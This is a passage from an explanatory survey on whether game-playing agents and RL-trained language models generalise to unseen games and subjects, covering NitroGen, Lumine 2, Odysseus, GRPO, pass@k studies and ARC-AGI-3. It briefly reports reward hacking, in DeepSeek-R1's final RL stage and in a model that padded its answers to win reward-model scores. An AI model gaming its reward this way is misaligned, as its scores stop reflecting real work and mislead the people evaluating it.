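Pretraining alone is enough for some games. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes Buddy, an agent that runs on general-purpose models and is told only to "win the game". Buddy finished the main quest of the game Dogwood, playing unassisted for 45 minutes or more and exploring the map to find places it needed. When also told to avoid unnecessary conflict, it ended the game through diplomacy. The researchers skipped combat in their main test runs, arguing that an agent can always get through difficult fights by first strengthening its character.

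Super Mario Land involves almost no reading or diplomacy, and general-purpose models play it badly. Shi and colleagues measured how far several of them travelled on five levels averaging 2,316 units in length. GPT-5.4 averaged 310 units, Claude Sonnet 4.6 348, and GLM-4.6V, the best of the group, 513. First-time human players get past the opening obstacles without much trouble. Newer models now exist and may do better.

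The set-up also made the game harder than necessary, because a single frame does not show which way an enemy is moving. DQN solved this problem by stacking four frames. An agent's score therefore depends partly on its harness. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers switch the harness's perception, memory and reasoning modules on and off across six popular games to test what each module contributes.

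### Forty thousand hours of other people's play

Recordings of people playing games are plentiful, but few show which buttons the player pressed. Some players, however, display their gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the buttons and sticks. When they checked it against recordings of the actual inputs, it identified the buttons correctly in 96 per cent of frames. They then covered the gamepad in the videos so that the agent trained on them could not copy the inputs from it.

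They also discarded stretches in which the player did little, because a model trained on them too often took no action. That left 40,000 hours covering more than 1,000 games. Fifteen of those games had over 1,000 hours each and together made up more than a third of the total.

Without further training, NitroGen completed some of 30 test tasks from ten commercial games. Some of these games have fixed layouts, which could have appeared in the training videos, and others generate a new layout every time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two kinds, which is evidence that the agent was not just replaying memorised routes. But this test did not withhold whole games from training.

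To test transfer to an unfamiliar game, the researchers removed one game from the training videos, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on a limited number of recordings of the removed game. They compared it with an identical network that learned from those recordings alone. They did this for a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike, which generates new levels and sends the player back to the start after each death.

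| Held-out test | Relative gain from earlier training |
|---|---|
| Roguelike, average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Role-playing game, average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours of data: combat | 52% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours of data: navigation | 25% |
| Role-playing game, 30 hours of data: tasks peculiar to the game | 5% |

The paper's headline figure of 52 per cent is a relative gain, which would raise a success rate of 20 per cent to about 30. It applies only after fine-tuning, so it does not show generality in the third sense. The first version of the abstract left the need for fine-tuning unclear, and Magne and colleagues added the words "when fine-tuned" to the version published at the CVPR conference.

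The comparison is nevertheless unusually well controlled. NitroGen has no language model and used no RL, and the two networks differed only in whether they had already learned to copy play in other games, so the gain is a fair measure of how much that learning transfers. The earlier training helped a lot with combat and navigation, which are similar in many games, and very little with what was specific to the new game.

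### SIMA 2 and the two Lumines

NitroGen cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead. Google DeepMind built its SIMA agents to carry out spoken or written requests in many games. Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts this aim with its earlier systems, which could master a game with enough training but needed a clear objective and a score to maximise. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced a version that uses Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, to reason about goals as well as follow instructions.

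SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing. Google DeepMind then tested it in games absent from its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 could also improve in a new game through its own play, with Gemini proposing tasks and estimating how well each attempt had gone. This practice needs no human recordings of the new game, but it changes the weights, so only the results from before it are evidence of zero-shot generalisation. The later results show that SIMA 2 can train itself.

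The first Lumine agent was trained on Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure game. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the agent finished the first act of the main story, which lasts about an hour, as efficiently as an expert player. It then completed an hour-long mission in a region it had never seen. Without fine-tuning, it also completed a 100-minute mission in another game, Wuthering Waves, and the five-hour first chapter of a third, Honkai: Star Rail.

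Its successor, described in *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), trained on far more games, with over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It sees only the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse. Zou reports that the agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. The agent also finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion it had not seen in training, and made progress in other unseen games, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero.

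*Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) compares Lumine 2's 23.7 hours on Cyberpunk 2077 with an average of about 27.3 hours for human players. People may stop to look around or do something else, so the shorter time does not show that the agent plays better. It is more impressive that the agent played through a whole story without getting permanently stuck. As far as Zou knows, no earlier agent had done this in a modern big-budget game.

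Lumine 2 also started from a pretrained model, which Faisal identifies as Qwen3.5-9B, a VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. The stories it completed therefore reflect both pretraining and game training. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would have to train a network of the same size from scratch on the same 10,000 hours. Kaneko reports that the team compared close combat, shooting, menus, navigation and driving across stages of training. A long first stage of training on gameplay improved all five, but a later stage made shooting worse while improving most of the others. So the interference seen in joint training can still occur in agents that start from a pretrained model.

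### What reinforcement learning adds

Shi and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller and weaker VLM than the ones that played Super Mario Land badly. They first trained it briefly to imitate the descriptions, reasoning and moves that a stronger model had written for about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos. They then trained it with RL on five levels of the game, with a reward at each turn equal to the distance Mario moved to the right.

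The RL stage used PPO, with a small convolutional network as the critic, which estimates future reward. A move was better than expected if the agent went on to earn more than the critic had estimated, and training used only those moves. Two methods popular for training language models, used without a learned critic, made little progress.

The agent survives longer on easy levels, so it collects more experience from them. Shi and colleagues corrected this imbalance by choosing each level with probability proportional to 1/N, where N is the average number of turns an attempt at it lasts. If attempts last 100 turns on one level and 50 on another, the agent plays the harder level twice as often and collects the same amount of experience from each.

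| Version of the model | Average distance on the five training levels |
|---|---|
| Before any game training | 270 |
| Warm-up only | 262 |
| RL only | 1,355 |
| Warm-up, then RL | 1,512 |
| Full length of the levels | 2,316 |

Nearly all of the skill came from RL. The warm-up achieved nothing by itself, though it made the later RL about 12 per cent more effective. Pretraining helped the model learn faster. On a difficult stretch of the first level, Shi and colleagues also trained a small network from random weights with PPO. It needed about twice as many samples to do equally well, and only did so after the researchers had cut its choices from 22 button combinations to eight sensible ones. Needing half as many samples is useful, but an eight-billion-weight model that writes several sentences per move needs much more computation for each sample.

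The gains were smaller on levels outside the training set. The trained model travelled more than five times as far as the original on the training levels, but it improved by only 41.5 per cent on the game's other five levels and 23.1 per cent on the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., a different game in the same series. The original covered only about an eighth of each training level. If it did about as well on Super Mario Bros., the trained model would cover only about 15 per cent of each level there.

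The new levels do not explain the whole drop, however. The researchers also tested the model on its training levels from 50 hand-picked starting points, and it improved by only 32.2 per cent. They used hand-picked starting points on the five other levels too. The model therefore gained about as much on unfamiliar levels as in unfamiliar positions on familiar ones. Much of what it learned may have been tied to the routes it usually took, as with the racing drone that replayed its turns. The hand-picked positions may also have been harder.

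RL did not noticeably damage what the model already knew. Even after tens of millions of game samples, the model's scores on three general tests of image understanding stayed within about two points of what they were before RL.

### Combining teachers from different games

Training on one game may teach a model habits that fail in the next. Yi, Yang and colleagues therefore trained one VLM with a separate teacher for each of several small browser games (*Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization*, 2026). The teachers are hand-written programs, not RL agents. They read the game's internal variables, such as the ball's position, and use them to choose a good move. The student VLM, based on Qwen3.5-4B, sees only the screen and the written instructions.

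The method has four steps:

1. Each teacher plays its own game, and the student learns from screenshots to copy its moves.
2. The student plays the same games while the teachers mark its moves. The system keeps the moments when the student was wrong or unsure.
3. The researchers train a screen-only copy of each teacher and test every copy on all the games. A copy that often disagrees with the correct moves is a sign that its teacher will be unhelpful elsewhere.
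4. The student trains on everything again, with more weight on corrections from the teachers whose copies did well.

Conflicts between teachers are easy to find. In NS-Shaft the player steers towards platforms to land on them, while in Cubefield the player steers away from blocks that look much the same. A student that learns equally from both is trained to respond to similar images in opposite ways.

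The researchers then tested the student on two games not used in training. In GeoDash the player jumps over obstacles, and in Doodle Jump the player steers from platform to platform.

| Method | GeoDash, successes out of 30 | Doodle Jump, successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| VLM without game training | 0 | 3 |
| The same VLM with a few examples in its prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Best student with a single teacher | 14 | 6 |
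| All teachers, corrections weighted equally | 7 | 8 |
| All teachers, corrections weighted by conflict | 26 | 24 |
| Fixed rhythm of moves, without looking | 16 | 0 |

The last row makes the GeoDash result less impressive, because an agent that jumps at regular intervals without seeing the screen beats the best single-teacher student. Doodle Jump is a better test, since jumping at regular intervals never succeeds there. The full method relies on vision in both games. When Yi and colleagues froze the picture at the first frame, the method's successes fell to one in GeoDash and none in Doodle Jump.

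Every method also failed all 30 attempts at a longer version of each task. These failures are weak evidence about endurance, because the researchers allowed only 100 moves, too few to finish the longer tasks.

In the GeoDash experiment, the formula standardises the teachers' error scores before turning them into weights. With two teachers, the standardised scores are always 1 and −1, so at the paper's settings the better teacher gets a weight of 1.69 and the other 0.31, however large or small the difference between them. The experiment supports favouring the more compatible teacher, but it does not show that the method can judge how much to favour it.

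Across a wider set of six unseen games, the benefit generally shrank as the controls and physics became less like those of the training games. Among the timing games, the average gain in progress fell from 19.8 percentage points in the most similar game to 3.9 in the least similar. Edge Surf, a steering game, was an exception, with a gain of 46.9 points. Yi and colleagues attributed this to its obstacles, which require the kind of steering the student had learned.

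### How new is an "unseen" game?

An agent's training data can leave out a game and still contain most of what a player needs to play it. Commercial games, including the ones in these tests, borrow heavily from one another.

| Test | What was new | What was probably familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Lumine 2 on Phantom Liberty | Story, missions and places | Controls, menus and combat from Cyberpunk 2077 |
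| The first Lumine on Honkai: Star Rail | Characters, story and turn-based combat | Menus and quest markers like those of Genshin Impact, by the same developer |
| NitroGen on a held-out role-playing game | The game itself | The genre, which supplied about 35% of the training hours |
| Odysseus on Super Mario Bros. | Levels and graphics | Running right, jumping gaps and avoiding enemies |
| The browser-game student on GeoDash | Graphics and obstacles | Jumping over obstacles, from Boxel Rebound |

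NitroGen's results suggest that this familiarity matters. The average gain was 25 per cent in the role-playing game, whose genre was common in the training videos, and 10 per cent in the roguelike, whose style and mechanics were rarer. Magne and colleagues offer the same explanation, but two games are too few to settle it.

Pretraining adds a source of contamination that did not affect DQN or AdA. Popular games have walkthroughs that list every mission in order, and a base model may have been trained on them. Phantom Liberty came out in 2023, and Minecraft has been one of the most written-about games for over a decade. Removing a game's recordings from an agent's training data does not remove any guides to that game from the base model's pretraining data. This contamination should inflate results that depend on knowing what to do, such as which door to open, more than those that depend on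 quick reactions, such as aiming a gun.

Odysseus has a more direct leak, because its 5,000 warm-up frames came from all ten levels, including the five on which the researchers later tested generalisation. Those five levels were unseen only during RL. The leak is probably minor, because the warm-up alone did not help the model get any further even on the training levels. Super Mario Bros. was not in the warm-up, but the base model's pretraining data could easily have included descriptions and pictures of it.

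Researchers could test transfer better by using games released after the base model's training data was collected, or by changing the rules of a familiar game so that its guides become misleading. ARC-AGI-3 goes further, using newly invented games without instructions. On the current evidence, agents like Lumine 2 can handle new stories and new titles with fixed weights if the games follow familiar conventions. This is a real advance on agents that failed when a bat was placed higher on the screen, but it is much less than the ability to play any game.

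### Memory and learning within the game

Zou reports that low-level control is no longer Lumine 2's main weakness, and that its recurring failures suggest problems with memory and with learning from what happens during play. The agent keeps the last 24 seconds of the screen and a longer record covering several minutes, which Kaneko says consists of up to 15 notes on what it thought and did. In a story that takes 23.7 hours, a character might mention a door code an hour before the player needs it, and the agent would almost certainly have lost it by then.

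The other agents have even less memory. Odysseus receives only the current frame, and the browser-game student receives one or two. Magne and colleagues found that NitroGen gained nothing from more than one past frame, but they chose tasks where the first frame already showed what to do. None of these designs leaves much room for the kind of in-context adaptation AdA showed.

A longer memory may not be enough. Most recordings show people playing a game they already understand, so an agent that copies them learns what to do once the rules are clear, but little about how people worked them out. Algorithm Distillation avoided this problem by training on whole histories of learning. The equivalent for commercial games would be complete recordings of people playing each game for the first time, and a memory long enough to connect a mistake in the first hour with a better decision in the third.

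## Does reinforcement learning on language models teach skills that carry across subjects?

The Super Mario agent Odysseus got most of its skill from RL, but RL improved it less on levels it had not trained on. Text is a better place to look for broad transfer, because the same language model can do algebra, write a program and draft a letter without changes to its weights or harness. Developers now routinely train these models further with RL, most often on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is not obvious that training on algebra should make a model better at programming, let alone at writing letters.

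### How a checker trains a model

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to the same question and a program grades them. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and runs code written for a programming problem against a set of tests. The model is the policy, each piece of text it produces is an action, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

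The best-known algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It does without PPO's critic network and uses the average reward of the group of answers instead. Each answer i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. With three right answers and one wrong one, the advantages are 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one, so a right answer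 gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. The model can therefore learn directly only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. If ρ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, training maximises the average of

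min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a right answer stops earning extra credit once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, for example from 0.010 to 0.012. The model has to write new answers before it can move further in that direction.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model, R1-Zero, by RL alone, with no worked solutions to copy. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It received rewards for correct final answers and for following the required layout. After 10,400 steps, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

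R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training. They increasingly included checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative methods, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly.

R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within an answer. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce written answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples, including some unrelated to reasoning. In the last stage of RL, DeepSeek added reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. It used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting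 flaws in the reward.

Other teams soon applied the method to diagrams, logic puzzles and tables, and by 2026 to tasks in a computer terminal. Most research on transfer uses smaller open models, which outside researchers can train several times under different conditions.

### New ability, or better reliability?

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve problems it could not solve before. It could also mean that the model already produced correct solutions now and then, and RL made it produce them more often. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

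pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5 per cent but a pass@100 of over 99 per cent.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. On a test of two problems, for example, the base model (the model before RL) might solve each problem in 5 per cent of attempts. After RL, it might solve one problem 90 per cent of the time and never solve the other. Its average pass@1 would have risen from 5 to 45 per cent, while its average pass@100 would have fallen from over 99 to 50 per cent.

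Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when allowed only a few attempts at a problem, but the base models caught up when allowed tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could.

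A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a number correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems to check for lucky guesses. On one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a random program will almost never pass every test.

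One study compared RL with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts allowed, so it had gained something the base model lacked. The comparison fairly tests what each method adds, but distillation, unlike RL, needs a stronger model to copy.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of solutions during RL to problems that the base model rarely solves. In its simplified account, the model has two ways of approaching such a problem, and training can settle on the wrong one before the right one has appeared. If the right approach appears in 2 per cent of answers, a group of 16 answers has a 72 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

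### The replies

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that it does, and that prolonged RL can uncover strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". But NVIDIA, the company behind ProRL, acknowledges in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and the model stopped improving or even got worse. Its next method, BroRL, instead increases the number of answers the model samples.

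*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training, not just the average. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

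This is a good reply to the inference from averages, but a model can fail 256 times at a problem it is able to solve. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

The answer also depends on the task and the size of the model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. On AIME problems, the smaller base model caught up with its RL-trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but the larger one never caught up. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, the RL-trained models stayed ahead at both sizes. Such puzzles are probably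 much rarer than competition mathematics in pretraining data, which would leave more for RL to teach.

Two studies examined models' internals. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link with reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour that RL built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations of arithmetic errors and concluded that RL changed the models' outputs but not those representations. The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a model could gain a few new features while its representation of arithmetic errors stayed the same.

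RL seems able, at least sometimes, to teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't. But in the ordinary training runs that Yue and colleagues tested, on subjects that pretraining covers well, it seems mostly to have made models more reliable at problems the base model could already solve some of the time.

Reliability still matters a great deal. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is useful only to somebody who can recognise the right answer among 99 wrong ones. A program can do that for code that has a good set of tests, but for most other work a person would have to do it.

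### The same task under new rules

The dispute over pass@k concerns problems similar to those a model trained on. The evidence that RL carries over to other kinds of problems often starts with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares RL with SFT on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rule each time. Scores are percentages.

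| Test with a changed rule | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, shown in pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved performance under the changed rule in every case, while SFT made it worse. SFT performance probably collapsed in the navigation task because the model had learned to answer "north" whatever the prompt said, so it got almost nothing right when the only valid answers were "left" and "right". Chu and colleagues also found that RL worked only after some SFT, because the model's output was otherwise too irregular.

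The paper's title has become a slogan for a broader claim than its experiments tested. A card game is still the same game when the king has a different value, so handling that change is closer to coping with new levels of a game than to carrying a skill from one subject to another.

### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between less closely related subjects. They evaluated more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that most that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains in other subjects. The models trained by RL transferred better than those trained by SFT. Because these models also differed in many other ways, the researchers ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT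 from a larger model's correct solutions, and another by RL, with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
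| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies are almost equal in mathematics but far apart in conversation and following instructions. Part of RL's advantage is that it did less damage to existing skills, which is valuable but is not the same as carrying a new skill across subjects. The RL copy's score for following instructions rose by less than a point, while the SFT copy's fell by 27. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than SFT did. This is expected, because RL trains a model on its own answers, whereas SFT trains it on somebody else's.

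Some of the gains may also have little to do with mathematics. Both copies gained more than 50 points on a planning test where the model had scored 10 per cent before the training. A capable model with a score that low was probably giving the wrong kind of answer, and almost any training in answering questions could fix that.

Training data also explains some of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the data each method learns from, and narrows the gap by filtering the SFT examples. The contrast that Huan and colleagues found therefore partly reflects differences in training data, rather than a fixed property of the two methods.

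*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later included Huan and colleagues' RL-trained model in a comparison, where it did much worse. It scored 1.2 on a writing test, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 7.2. Huan and colleagues' tests could not have shown this weakness, because they mostly have short answers that a program can check.

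### Six subjects compared

Cheng and colleagues studied how training a model on one subject affects its performance on others. They collected Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers, covering mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They then trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each subject and tested every copy on all six.

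The model improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever subject it had trained on, but it improved noticeably at logic, simulation or tables only when it had trained on that subject. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other subjects raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Pretraining had already covered a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and training on any subject was enough to bring that knowledge out. It had covered much less of the other three subjects, so the models still had to learn them. They note that other studies have raised mathematics scores by rewarding models at random, or even for wrong answers, although this works much better with Qwen models than with others. If random rewards can raise mathematics scores, higher mathematics scores after training on code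 are weak evidence that skills carried over from code to mathematics.

The pattern also appears in finished models. Cheng and colleagues compared their Guru model, trained on all six subjects, with two models trained mainly on mathematics from the same base model.

| Test | Guru, 32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | SimpleRL, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.3 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
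| GPQA (science) | 50.6 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| HiTab (tables) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A model that solves nearly half of a difficult mathematics exam might be expected to manage a logic puzzle, and because the scoring gives partial credit, even guessing should score above 1 per cent. The two mathematics models may often have failed to give a complete answer in the required form, which would make their reasoning look worse than it was.

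Training on harder problems in one subject can also lower scores in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained on mostly difficult mathematics problems, the AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

Training on all six subjects together worked at least as well as training on the target subject alone, though the mixed copy also had six times as many problems in total. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also found little interference between mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and agent tasks, and found that training on one reasoning-heavy subject improved results on others. Joint training on Atari went much worse, probably because the Atari networks started from random weights, while a pretrained model already has a shared way of representing text on all these subjects.

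### Training on conversation instead

A letter has no single correct answer to check against, so a study of transfer from mathematics to writing has to change the reward as well as the subject. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two changes. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, taken from mathematics, a mixture of academic subjects or ordinary conversations. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model, which scores an answer without seeing the correct one. The last column of the table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won in AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation.

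| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Academic subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training a model on conversation improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. A model trained with a checker improved at conversation but remained far behind the one trained on conversation. More data didn't help, as an earlier model trained on 46 times as many academic questions scored only 30.3.

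In the programming column, training on mathematics raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points, and training on conversation raised it by 23.8. These nearly equal gains suggest a common cause, such as the model learning to work through a question and finish its answer, which it could have learned from almost any prompts. Yin and colleagues describe the gains as transfer between domains, but if the model were applying mathematical skill to programming, mathematics should have helped more than conversation.

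Yin and colleagues have evidence that the gains go beyond better formatting. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent, and formatting errors were rare to begin with. The training subject also mattered slightly on the hardest problems, with an AIME score of 14.3 after training on mathematics and 11.7 after training on conversation.

Zeng and colleagues also found that training on reasoning alone does little for open-ended tasks. After training on only mathematics and science, their model scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user requests. When they added everyday conversations, it scored 84.8 and its reasoning scores barely changed. When they trained on conversation alone, the model inflated its answers to get higher scores from the reward model, and they stopped the run after about 150 steps.

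That last result seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, whose best chat model was trained only on conversation. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the reward model and the limit on answer length. The length limit probably mattered, because Yin and colleagues cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues eventually allowed 24,576, which left far more room for padding.

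### Do skills carry between agent tasks?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions in tasks that take many turns. The RL stage used only a terminal, where the agent types commands. The model's prediction score rose by 14.2 points for the terminal, 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to other tools. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. However, the gains on the other tasks appeared within the first ten steps of RL, which is very little time to learn about web search from a terminal. The model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction, so it may mainly have learned what the task was.

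*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents on one text environment and tested them on others. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (pushing boxes) and SciWorld (simple science experiments). In the comparison that included all four, the agent trained on SciWorld came first or tied for first on every other task. Similar subject matter did not reliably predict transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and using objects in rooms, but the agent trained on ALFWorld did worse on SciWorld than the agent trained on WebShop. The ranking also depended on the starting model. With a different one, training on ALFWorld was as good as any alternative.

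Transfer is easier to find between closely related areas. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by RL. Its scores on standard mathematics tests improved only in the RL stage. The score for real analysis doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although that field supplied only 6.7 per cent of the RL problems. This is good evidence that a skill spread, though only within mathematics.

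### How much of the breadth comes from pretraining?

An RL-trained language model satisfies the second sense of generality, one network for many trained tasks, better than Gato or Newt did. It handles mathematics, programming and conversation with one set of weights, and adding subjects to its training does little harm to its performance. It also answers questions it has never seen with those weights fixed, as the third sense requires. But the subject of a new question is rarely new, because pretraining has usually covered it.

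DQN began with random weights, so all it learned about Breakout came from playing the game. The 4-billion-weight model that Yin and colleagues used already solved 71.6 per cent of MATH500 before RL, which added about 8 points. RL added much more for R1-Zero on AIME problems, but still in subjects the base model had already learned something about. Pretraining seems to provide most of the range of subjects, while RL mainly improves performance within that range.

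Subjects that pretraining covers thinly are the best place to look for an exception, because any broad skill that RL taught should show up there. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models improved least on these subjects when trained only on others. RL did teach the models to solve zebra puzzles, but only when their training included zebra puzzles.

This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text the base models were trained on. A cleaner experiment would pretrain two models on the same text, but remove a whole subject, such as chemistry, from one model's corpus. Both models would then get the same RL on mathematics. If both improved at chemistry, RL would have taught something that carries across subjects, but if only the model pretrained on chemistry improved, RL would be bringing out knowledge it already had.

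## What do the ARC-AGI-3 results show about adapting to games without instructions?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Its designers invented 135 turn-based games and made them by hand, and players are told neither the rules nor the goal. The new games are meant to remove an advantage that language models get from pretraining, which has usually covered the subject of a question even when the model has never seen the question itself.

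When a game has no instructions, a network with fixed weights can learn how it works only by playing it. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore mainly a test of in-context adaptation, like the XLand tasks in which AdA had to discover hidden rules. Unlike AdA, the models tested on ARC-AGI-3 did not train in a world built by the designers of their test.

### Games with nothing explained

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game but include at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the public game cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another pours paint, and the player must work out that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner of the screen. The prompt for language models says only that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to reply.

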